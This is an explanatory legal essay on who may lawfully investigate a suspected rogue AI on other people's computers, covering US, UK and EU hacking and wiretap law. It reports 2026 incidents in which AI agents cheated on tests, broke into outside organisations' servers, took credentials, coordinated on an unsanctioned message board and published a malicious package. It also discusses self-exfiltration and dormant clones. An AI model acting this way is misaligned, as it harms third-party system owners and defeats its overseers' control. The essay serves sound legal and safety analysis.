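# Who may lawfully investigate a suspected rogue AI outside its owner's systems

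## What does it mean to investigate an AI outside its owner's systems?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone intended it. Anyone investigating a suspected one will want to know what it did, where it is running and whether it is still active. Much of the evidence may be on computers, networks and accounts that belong to strangers. Most countries make it a crime to use another person's computer without authorization (permission from the computer's owner or from the law), so an investigator with a good reason to look may have no right to. How far this restricts an investigation depends partly on who is investigating, which could be the model's owner (the company that developed it and holds the rights in it), a victim, a security firm, an independent researcher, a hosting company, the police, a regulator or a foreign government.

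The question became a practical one in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into another company's servers.

### Where the weights are

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it act on other computers. An agent can therefore act on a machine in Frankfurt while its weights stay in a data centre in Texas. For an investigator, this is a very different situation from a copy of the weights running in Frankfurt.

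If the model's weights have not left the owner's systems, every action the agent takes outside them starts as a computation on hardware the owner controls. The owner has logs, often including the model's written reasoning, and can stop the agent by shutting down the process that runs it. But the owner cannot fully see the outside systems the agent reached, where it may have left damage, files or stolen passwords.

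If a copy of a model's weights runs outside the owner's systems, the owner cannot shut it down and has logs only of what happened before the weights left. The search for the copy is much the same whether the model copied its own weights to a computer the owner does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration, or a human thief took them.

### The incidents of 2026

In all the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026, the agents' weights stayed with their owner, as far as anyone has shown. The most serious incident hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the agents reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI reported in its technical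 account that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,000 actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

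The incident also involved other people's property. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had used four accounts on four other services. They relayed outgoing traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said that it had notified law enforcement. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) recounts that the public learned only on 21 July that the attacker was the AI agent itself, with no human involved. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI set off an investigation, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials,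 and its own investigation had found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account. The two companies thus linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by reading their own records and comparing notes, with help from the files on the third company's platform.

OpenAI took nine days from the discovery to stop the models, even though it controlled every machine they ran on. It reported that it had shut down the relevant family of models by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main one on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

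Anthropic reviewed its own tests after reading OpenAI's disclosure. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. At one organisation, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them belonging to a security company. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Unlike Hugging Face, which caught its intruder before the AI's owner did, these organisations might never have known if Anthropic had not read its logs.

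In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the posting stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, and that the researchers took this as a sign that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. This is an inference from timing, but it is consistent with OpenAI still having control of the agents.

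Later reports described more sites. The count was at least 12 in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) and more than ten in Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), which noted that the behaviour did not amount to hacking. On 25 September OpenAI added two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), the agents had read public information there, and OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to the agency's data. "Rogue AI" thus covers anything from reading a public page in an unexpected way to taking over another firm's servers, so how much an investigator needs to examine the systems an AI reached depends on what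 it did there.

### Has a copy ever got away?

No escaped copy had been confirmed as of December 2026. In June, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control in *Signals in the Noise*, but could not test their methods on real incidents because nobody had confirmed one. After the July break-ins, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* on 9 October that AI systems had broken out of their confinement and into other people's systems, but he still classed full escape as hypothetical. Escape is plausible, though, because models in laboratory tests have already broken into practice machines and started working copies of a model there.

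The lack of a confirmed case may not be very reassuring, because an escaped copy could plausibly run for some time before any outsider could tell. Bollinger and colleagues listed twelve traces that a rogue system might leave and rated how easily an outsider could detect each. They rated the feasibility of detecting a system that replicates itself across other people's infrastructure as low, rising to high only with regulatory access to company data.

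The essay *…but have the weights left the server?*, written after the Hugging Face disclosure, argues that OpenAI should have to show that no copy of its model is running on someone else's computer, though it concedes that an escape does not seem very likely. OpenAI moved the known copies of the model into restricted storage and removed them from their original locations, but this alone cannot rule out a copy it doesn't know about. Anthropic stated explicitly that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of its three incidents. Both companies are describing their own logs, so an outsider has to trust their accounts or get access to check them.

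When a model's weights are stolen, investigators lose the logs and off switch that a supplier keeps when it rents out access. Bollinger and colleagues argue that as AI performance comes to depend more on computing power spent while a model runs, a copy of the weights alone matters less than what an agent can do through rented access. They may well be right about where most trouble will come from. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a definition under which control is lost only when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's July incident was expensive but probably doesn't meet that definition, while an escaped copy might.

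### The running case

A hypothetical case helps clarify the legal questions. A US developer suspects that a copy of its model is running on a server in Ohio that a person or an AI rented with a stolen card. The copy relays its traffic through a hacked home router in the Netherlands and posts messages on a public wiki in Germany. A second copy seems to be running in a country that does not cooperate with US investigators.

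Apart from the escaped copies, these details resemble events in 2026, when OpenAI's agents used outsiders' accounts as relays and filled a German wiki with messages. The hosting company, the cardholder, the Dutch household and the people who run the wiki have done nothing wrong. Their machines and accounts are third-party systems, which belong neither to the model's owner nor to the responder (any private party investigating the incident). The developer only suspects that the thing in Ohio is its model, and it might be another company's model or a person.

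An investigator might take seven steps:

1. Read its own logs. The developer looks for the moment the file left, perhaps a very large outgoing transfer or an unfamiliar login.
2. Read public pages and public server logs. The wiki's edit history gives the text and time of each post and sometimes the address it came from.
3. Ask the hosting company for records. The company in Ohio has the payment details, the addresses that logged in and the volume of traffic. These are non-content records, data about communications. What the messages say is content, which the law usually guards more closely.
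4. Use a marker in the files that reports where they are. The developer has to plant it in advance. When someone opens or runs the files elsewhere, the marker sends a signal home from a computer that is not the developer's.
5. Log in to the rented server. The developer may even hold a working password, if the copy left one in the logs on its way out. Holding a password is different from having permission to use it.
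6. Watch traffic through the router. This might lead to the second copy. It would also pick up whatever the Dutch household does online.
7. Copy or delete the weights. A copy preserves evidence. Deletion stops the model on that server and may destroy the record of what it was doing there.

The last step might not eliminate the AI, even if everyone agreed to it. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system under containment may leave dormant clones on other devices, so an investigator who wipes one server could have to start again. That is a reason to find any other copies before touching the first, and so to take steps 4 to 6, which raise serious legal problems. Security specialists use the term active defence for measures beyond passive protection, from decoys on one's own network to action on an attacker's machine. Hack-back is the part of active defence that enters or alters another party's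 computer without authorization. Logging in to the Ohio server or deleting the weights there without permission would be hack-back.

### Crimes and lawsuits, companies and computers, consent and court orders

Criminal law lets the state prosecute and punish, while civil law lets an injured person or company sue, usually for money or for an order that makes somebody do or stop doing something. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, both defines crimes and gives people who suffer damage or loss from a violation a right to sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains this in discussing the liability of AI developers whose agents break in, which no court has yet settled, but the same statute applies to a human who goes in after the agent. A developer that logs in to the Ohio server therefore risks both prosecution and a lawsuit. The hosting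 company could still sue even if a sympathetic prosecutor decided not to bring charges, and a promise from the company not to sue would not bind a prosecutor.

Power over a company is also different from power over a computer. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026), the chief legal officers of their states, asked OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the Hugging Face intrusion. The letter relied on people at the company to find and keep the records, and did not authorize anyone to search a server. A search warrant lets police search a machine or the place where it is kept, and a remote search warrant lets them search a computer over a network without going there. In Ohio the authorities can use both kinds of power, because US courts can reach the hosting company and its hardware. They may have neither for the second copy. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with an AI entrenched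 across borders will require either countries to coordinate or one country to violate another's sovereignty.

The remaining distinction is between permission from a machine's owner and permission from a court. An owner can consent quickly, but also sets the terms. After the July incident, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, work on its premises for a total of six days. It gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts but kept the right to remove non-public information from what they published. The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an excellent precedent, and they did see far more than any outsider could have, but only what OpenAI had agreed to show them. A court can order access that a company would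 rather refuse, but someone has to persuade a judge first, and the order applies only within the court's jurisdiction.

In the running case, the hosting company could let the developer examine its server right away. That consent would not cover the router in the Netherlands, for which the developer would need the household's permission. To ask for it, the developer needs the household's name and address, but it has only the IP address the traffic came from. The internet provider can match that IP address to a customer, but it has its own privacy duties.

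## When does entering someone else's computer to follow an AI become a crime?

A responder that has permission from the owner of every machine it examines faces little risk under anti-hacking law. Without that permission, whether entry is a crime in the United States depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Congress passed the first version in 1984 to stop people from breaking into computers, and the Act's wording does not distinguish between an intruder and someone who follows the intruder in.

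### The offences and the right to sue

Subsection (a)(2) is the offence a responder is most likely to commit. It applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains" information from a protected computer. Almost any computer a responder might want to enter is protected, because the definition covers machines used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including machines abroad whose use affects US commerce. A responder who logs in to look for evidence will find it hard not to obtain information. The word "intentionally" describes the access, so a prosecutor need not prove that the responder meant to steal or do harm. A developer might have a defence if it mistook the Ohio server for one of its own, but probably not if it knew the server was a stranger's.

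A first offence under (a)(2) carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. The Act also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so a developer that tries a password and fails may still have committed a crime.

Subsection (a)(5) covers damage, which the Act defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", programs, systems or information. One version of the offence is intentionally causing damage without authorization by sending a program or command. The other two apply to a person who gains access without authorization and then either causes damage recklessly or causes both damage and loss without meaning to. A responder with no right to be on a server therefore risks criminal liability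 for any accident there, such as crashing a database while copying a disk.

Victims of a violation have two years to sue. Most private plaintiffs have to show at least $5,000 of loss in a one-year period, though a few other harms, such as physical injury or a threat to public safety, also allow a claim. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system. A hosting company that pays specialists for a few days to find out who logged in could reach $5,000 even if the responder broke nothing. The basic crime has no such minimum, though some of the heavier penalties do.

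Courts have not settled how broadly to read "loss". When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent was using Amazon's site, the trial judge counted as loss the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block the agent. On appeal, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, undid her order for other reasons and expressly left the meaning of "loss" undecided.

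### Public pages and closed gates

Most of the litigation has been about the word "authorization". In the 2021 case *Van Buren v. United States*, a police sergeant had used his valid login to a police database to look up a licence plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to reach that information by computer, whatever his motive. They described the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a part of it such as a folder.

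In footnote 8 of the ruling, the Court declined to decide what a gate is made of. It might have to be technical, like a password, or a contract or written policy might be enough. The Congressional Research Service sets out three possible readings:

- A written rule counts if it puts some part of a computer off limits altogether, as opposed to limiting what people may use it for.
- The test is mostly technical, but written rules help to show what a technical barrier means. A password protects less if the company hands it out and lets people use it.
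- The footnote leaves room for earlier rulings in which a company revoked somebody's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

Suppose anybody can open a folder on the Ohio server without a password, but the hosting company's terms forbid outsiders from looking at customers' files. Opening the folder could be a crime on the first reading but probably isn't on the second, and a responder can't know in advance which reading a court will choose.

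Step 2 of the running case, reading public pages, is legally much safer. hiQ, a data analytics company, collected information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone with a web browser could see, and LinkedIn sent a letter telling it to stop. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found a serious question whether access can be "without authorization" when a site does not generally require permission. *hiQ’s Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed*, by Farella Braun + Martel, the firm that represented hiQ, explains that the court distinguished computers that need no authorization from those that need it, whether or not the visitor has it. Public pages are in the first group. A responder who reads the German wiki's edit history is very unlikely to violate the Act, even if the wiki's operators later object.

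The ruling has limits, however. It came at an early stage of the case, when hiQ only had to raise serious questions, not prove its claims. It does not bind federal courts in Ohio, which is in another circuit. It also did not protect hiQ from other claims. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A researcher who invents an identity to join a members-only forum where an AI is posting would risk a similar contract claim and would also be getting past a restriction on access.

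Server logs are harder because most operators keep them private. Sometimes an operator exposes a log by mistake, and anyone who guesses its address can read it. A jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer under the Act after he and a partner collected about 114,000 email addresses from an AT&T server by guessing web addresses. In 2014 an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court did not decide whether guessing an address is a crime. A cautious responder would ask the wiki's operators for the log.

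### Who can let a responder into the rented server

Even with a user's permission, access can be unlawful if the computer's owner has objected. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it caused messages to be sent inside Facebook with its users' agreement, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held it liable. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the central point that once Facebook had objected, Power needed authorization both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored it on its servers.

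In the running case, three parties might seem able to consent to step 5, logging in to the server in Ohio.

The hosting company is the best one to ask for permission, because it owns the hardware and decides who may use it. Once it learns that the customer paid with a stolen card, it can presumably end the rental under its own terms, and then nobody else has an obvious claim to decide who may enter. But the developer only suspects what is going on. If the customer turns out to be honest, the reasoning in *Power Ventures* suggests that the customer's permission matters too.

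If a thief rents a server with someone else's card, the cardholder has no rights over the server and cannot give anyone permission to enter it. The cardholder can dispute the charge and warn the hosting company.

The account holder is the person or AI that signed up. A human thief is unlikely to cooperate, and got the account by deceiving the hosting company. An AI probably cannot give permission. Smith called Perplexity's agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He was deciding who can commit the offence, but it would be odd if software that cannot commit it could authorise someone else's access. Wu quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that an account gives rights to "the account holder and her agents", so an honest customer whose account the AI has hijacked could ask a responder to log in on her behalf. After *Power Ventures*, however, she could not authorise this if the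 hosting company objected.

Whoever consents should say which machine the responder may enter, whether it may copy or delete anything, and how long the permission lasts. A responder that has permission to read one customer's disk but also opens another's may be exceeding its authorized access, just as an employee would be by opening a locked folder.

### Passwords the model left behind

The developer in the running case may find a working password for the Ohio server in its own logs. Using it would be more like *United States v. Nosal* (2016) than *Van Buren*, where the employer had issued the password. In *Nosal*, former employees of a recruitment firm got into its database with a login lent by a colleague who still worked there. The Ninth Circuit held that they acted without authorization, because the firm had already cancelled their access and the colleague had no power to restore it.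 A password that a rogue copy left in a log is a weaker basis for entry than one lent by an employee.

The developer might argue that it is the account holder because its own software opened the account. Wu points out that the law of agency treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and argues that a company whose AI agent carries out a task for a user should normally share that user's right of entry. If a developer's agent signs up for a free storage service in the ordinary way during a test, the developer has a decent claim to the account and could probably log in. The claim is much weaker if an escaped copy rented a server with a stolen card, since nobody gave it that task and the hosting company agreed only because of a fraud. Claiming the account would also be awkward for a developer that wants to deny responsibility for what the copy did with it.

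Using passwords that an AI has stolen from other people is more clearly off limits. In July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The quickest way for a responder to check whether such credentials still work is to try them, but that would mean accessing, or attempting to access, a system whose owner has not given permission. Telling the owner, who can cancel the credentials, is almost as quick. Passing a password to its owner this way should not violate the Act's separate ban on password trafficking, which requires an intent to defraud.

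### Is a marker an access?

The Act does not define "access". In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a part of one, and in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied this to an AI agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks its assistant to find a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. In March the trial judge relied on *Power Ventures* to bar the agents from Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court lifted the ban. Smith wrote that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. MediaPost's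 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court turned down a further request from Amazon.

The ruling gives a responder little reason to think it may lawfully send its own AI agent into the Ohio server. The responder would be both the user who gives the order and the company that runs the tool, and its machines would connect directly to someone else's. Smith left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry, and Ropes & Gray warn that a court may rule differently on an agent that contacts another party's servers directly. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overturning it. Using an AI does not seem to change the legal position of the person who assigns it the task.

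The ruling is more useful for step 4, the marker that reports where a file is. Loading weights stored in the safer file formats doesn't run any code, so the developer would put the marker in something that travels with the weights, such as a document, a setup script or a decoy password. The legal risk depends on which the developer chooses.

The safest marker is a decoy password for a service that the developer runs. When somebody tries it, the developer's server records the time and the visitor's address, and the developer has not entered anyone else's computer. A document that links to an image on the developer's server is nearly as safe. The software that opens the document fetches the image and reveals its address, as any browser does when it loads a page. Smith discusses an earlier case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a trial court declined to treat a browser extension as accessing Facebook's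 computers when it passively logged data that Facebook had already sent to users. The comparison is imperfect because those users had chosen to install the extension, whereas nobody in Ohio agreed to a marker.

If a script runs on the stranger's machine, lists its users and files and sends the list back to the developer, a court could well find that the developer used the script to enter the machine, because the developer wrote it to take information from inside the computer. The developer would reply that it never sent the script there, since the thief or the model carried it. A court might or might not accept this. Some bills to legalise hack-back have included an express exception for location markers, which suggests that their sponsors did not think the existing law was clear.

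With an AI, the marker could also be a note that the developer leaves among the files, or on the wiki, telling the model to report its location. If the copy followed the instruction, the developer would be directing software on a computer in Ohio without connecting to it. This could be seen as no more an access than writing a letter, or as taking control of a program on someone else's machine, which is the situation that Smith declined to address.

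### Copying and deleting the weights

Copying the weights (step 7) can turn a minor offence into a serious one. A responder who enters without authorization and copies them has obtained information, and the maximum sentence rises to five years if that information is worth more than $5,000. The weights of a leading model are worth far more than that. The Act makes no exception for information the intruder already owns.

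Deleting data makes it unavailable, which fits the Act's definition of damage. If the hosting company or others lose at least $5,000 as a result, a first offence of intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison. The offence requires only that someone knowingly "causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and intends the damage, so a person can commit it without accessing the computer. A marker that erases the files when somebody opens them is therefore much riskier for a developer than one that only reports an address.

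The owner of the weights might argue, as it could not elsewhere, that deleting them is lawful because the offence is to cause damage "without authorization" and a company can authorize the destruction of its own data. That argument is weaker if deletion affects anything else, and wiping the weights from a running server will usually stop other programs. The files may also contain the customer's work or turn out to be another company's model. Nor does the argument cover the unauthorized login that came first. The lawful way to get the same result is for the hosting company to copy the disk and switch the server off, which it can do on its own hardware.

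### Good motives, stolen property and emergencies

The Act's only exception for investigators covers the authorized work of US law enforcement and intelligence agencies, not victims, researchers or people recovering what someone stole from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* concludes that the provisions against hacking ostensibly make it a crime to hack back. Under *Van Buren*, a corrupt motive does not turn permitted access into a crime, so an admirable motive seems unlikely to make forbidden access lawful. The Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy is not part of the Act.

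Owning the weights does not help much either, because the Act protects computers, and a right to a file does not include a right to enter the machine that holds it. Under a traditional rule of US civil law, an owner may sometimes go onto another person's land, at a reasonable time and in a reasonable way, to retrieve physical goods that ended up there through no fault of the owner. A developer might ask a court to extend this rule to servers, but it fits poorly because the developer still has its own copy of the weights and wants to destroy the other copy, not retrieve it. The rule is also a defence to a lawsuit for trespass on land and would not obviously protect anyone from a criminal charge.

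The general defence of necessity excuses a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. US courts that recognise it usually require that the harm was imminent, that breaking the law could be expected to prevent it, and that no legal alternative existed. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court said it was an open question whether federal courts can allow the defence when a statute does not provide for it.

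On the facts in Ohio, a necessity defence would almost certainly fail, since the developer can call the hosting company. It would be more plausible if a copy were shutting down a hospital's systems, the hosting company did not answer, and a responder used a password it already had to stop only that process. Even then, the defence would cover only what was needed to end the emergency. It would not cover a later investigation, such as reading the disk to find out how the copy got there, because by then there would be time to ask for permission. A person who acts out of necessity may also still have to pay for any damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a ship's crew reasonably kept their vessel tied to a dock in a storm, and its owner had to compensate the dock's owner for the damage.

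Self-defence is a worse fit because it justifies force against an attacker, and neither the hosting company nor the Dutch household has attacked anyone. Interfering with an innocent person's property to stop someone else falls under the defence of necessity, with all the conditions just described.

### British and European law

UK law would apply if the responder or one of the machines were in the UK. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause "a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorized. It is stricter than the US Act because the offender does not have to get in or obtain anything. Typing a password into a stranger's login page can be enough. The UK Act may also cover more markers, because a developer that plants one causes a stranger's computer to perform a function.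 A court would still have to find that the developer intended to reach data held there. The maximum sentence is two years, or ten for an unauthorized act that is intended to impair a computer or recklessly risks impairing one. A responder that honestly believed it had consent has some protection, because the offence requires knowledge that the access is unauthorized.

A good motive is no defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal and then worried that its website was fraudulent. He had tested the site by altering a web address to see whether he could reach other directories. The judge accepted that he meant no harm, expressed regret and fined him £400. Prosecutions like this one have prompted proposals for a statutory defence for researchers. Necessity offers less protection than in the US, because the nearest English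 defence, duress of circumstances, generally requires a threat of death or serious injury.

In the European Union, the 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets a minimum that national laws must meet. Article 3 requires countries to criminalise intentional access without right, but only where the offender commits it "by infringing a security measure" and the case is not minor. This is milder than the US or UK Act, because countries need not criminalise opening an unprotected folder on a server. Under the directive's preamble, a breach of terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, which resolves for Europe much of what footnote 8 left open. The directive is stricter than US law about passwords. Countries must criminalise obtaining or passing on a password with the intention that someone use it for one of the offences, whereas the US ban on trafficking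 requires an intent to defraud. They must also criminalise deleting data without right, except in minor cases, with no equivalent of the $5,000 threshold.

National laws can go further, and a responder must obey them. The router in the running case is in the Netherlands, where the offence covers any intentional and unlawful entry into a computer. Under Dutch law, breaking through security is only one way to enter unlawfully. Another is using a false key, which can include another person's password. German law, which would apply to the wiki, requires the offender to overcome protection against access, but courts have convicted people even when that protection was weak. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for connecting to a database with a password he had found stored in readable text inside a company's software while investigating a fault for a client. He had reported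 that the database exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of shoppers. A higher court upheld the conviction that November.

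## May responders watch traffic or obtain records from hosting companies?

Permission from the hosting company in Ohio would let the developer access the server without breaking anti-hacking law, but US privacy statutes would still limit what the developer may read there. These statutes protect the people whose messages, files and account details pass through the company's machines, and they restrict the company as well as the developer. They matter most for step 3 of the running case, asking the hosting company for records, and step 6, watching traffic through the router.

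### Three statutes

Congress divided the subject by type of information and by whether the information is moving:

- The Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. §§ 2510–2522) protects the content of communications in transit, such as an email or a file on its way across a network.
- The Stored Communications Act (§§ 2701–2713) protects content that a service provider is storing, along with records about its customers, such as names, payment details and login addresses.
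- The pen register statute (§§ 3121–3127) protects addressing data in transit, which shows who is connecting to whom and when. A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers somebody dialled.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual*, an older guide for prosecutors, compares the header of an internet packet to the address on an envelope and the rest of the packet to the letter inside. Recording only headers falls under the pen register statute, while recording whole packets usually falls under the Wiretap Act. Some data is hard to classify, since an email's subject line can be content, and so can a web address that includes someone's search terms.

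Illegal interception carries up to five years in prison, and victims can sue for statutory damages of $10,000 or more. According to the Department, courts have not accepted misunderstanding the law as a defence for private defendants in civil wiretapping cases. Passing on intercepted content is a separate offence for anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that the interception was illegal. A researcher who receives a recording of a rogue AI's traffic should therefore ask how the sender got it. A court might still admit an illegal recording as evidence, because the Act's rule excluding illegal interceptions covers phone calls and spoken conversations but not internet traffic.

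Traffic between two copies of a model probably counts as an electronic communication under the Wiretap Act. The Act defines the term as "any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence" over a system that affects interstate or foreign commerce, and it does not require a human sender. A person who exchanged messages with one of the copies could sue over an interception, though the copies themselves could not.

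Most courts hold that interception means acquiring a message while it is being sent. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this test in *Luis v. Zang* (2016) and let a man sue the maker of spyware that had allegedly captured his messages in transit. Reading the same messages later, from a disk, falls under the Stored Communications Act. A responder who, without permission, enters an email account to read a rogue AI's messages can violate both that Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

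### Monitoring by the hosting company

Without a court order, a responder can lawfully intercept content only under an exception to the Wiretap Act. The most useful exception is for communications providers, whose employees and agents may intercept messages on the provider's network if this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. The Department describes a case in which a phone company investigating devices used to steal long-distance service lawfully recorded the first two minutes of every illegal call. The hosting company in Ohio has a similar reason to look, since its customer paid with a stolen card.

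The monitoring has to be reasonable and closely connected to a threat to the provider. In *United States v. Councilman* (2005), an appeals court said the exception indisputably did not allow a provider to read customers' email in the hope of a commercial advantage. The hosting company could take on the developer's engineers as its agents to find out how the fraud worked and whether the software was attacking other customers. It would have a much harder time justifying recording traffic only to help the developer find a second copy of its model.

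Police cannot use the provider's exception by asking the provider to record communications for them. In *McClelland v. McGrath* (1998), officers investigating a kidnapping had allegedly asked a phone company to intercept a suspect's calls. The judge held that they could not do so without court approval, even if the company could have listened on its own initiative. A hosting company that monitors first and reports afterwards is therefore in a simpler legal position than one that calls the police and then starts monitoring.

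### Parties to the conversation and public posts

A private person may intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if one party has consented in advance, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. This exception covers the victim of an intrusion reasonably well. In *United States v. Mullins* (1993), an appeals court treated the owner of a computer system as a party to the commands someone sends to it. On that reasoning, Hugging Face could lawfully record the commands OpenAI's agents sent to its servers. A developer can likewise record what a visitor sends to a decoy service it runs.

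The consent exception works less well for a computer that only relays traffic. If the copy in Ohio sends a message through the Dutch router to a copy elsewhere, the router's owner may not be a party to the message. For this reason, the Department advises prosecutors to be cautious about relying on consent in hacking cases and suggests that the exception for computer trespassers may be safer.

Consent can also come from a notice. A person who uses a system after seeing a login banner that says the operator monitors it has usually consented to the monitoring. Many hosting companies put similar language in their terms of service. A court would have to decide whether an AI that clicked "I agree" had consented to anything, but the company might not need that consent if it is a party to the communication or is investigating fraud against its own service. About a dozen states, including California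 but not Ohio, have stricter laws that generally require every party's consent.

The law is much clearer about the German wiki. The Wiretap Act allows anyone to intercept electronic communications sent through a system set up to be readily accessible to the general public. Congress meant this to cover public bulletin boards. In *Snow v. DirecTV* (2006), an appeals court treated a bulletin board as public even though visitors had to register, choose a password and certify that they had no connection with DirecTV. Reading what an AI posts on such a board is therefore unlikely to be wiretapping, although using a false identity could still lead to a contract claim.

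### Is a rogue AI a computer trespasser?

In 2001 Congress added an exception that lets the owner of a computer invite investigators to watch an intruder. It covers communications sent "to, through, or from" the computer, so it also works for relays. Four conditions apply:

- The computer's owner or operator authorizes the interception.
- The person doing it acts "under color of law" and is lawfully engaged in an investigation.
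- That person has reasonable grounds to believe that the intruder's communications will be relevant to the investigation.
- The interception picks up only communications to or from the intruder.

A person acts under color of law by working for the government or at its direction. A developer, victim or security firm acting alone therefore cannot rely on the exception, but may do the technical work if the police direct it. The authority ends when the investigation ends, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Field Guidance on New Authorities That Relate to Computer Crime* (2003), a repost of guidance on the new law.

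Whether the exception covers a rogue AI depends on how 18 U.S.C. § 2510(21) defines a computer trespasser. The term means "a person who accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "thus has no reasonable expectation of privacy" in communications passing through it. It excludes anyone "known by the owner or operator" of the computer to have "an existing contractual relationship" with them for access to all or part of it.

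An AI is probably not a "person" under the Wiretap Act, which defines the word to cover government employees and agents, individuals, and organisations such as companies and trusts. If a human thief is running the stolen weights, the thief is the trespasser and the trespasser exception applies as usual. If the model copied itself and nobody is directing it, then on a strict reading there is no trespasser, and police would need a different exception or a court order. A judge might reject this result as absurd, since Congress wanted to help the victims of break-ins and could hardly have meant to give software more privacy than a human intruder.

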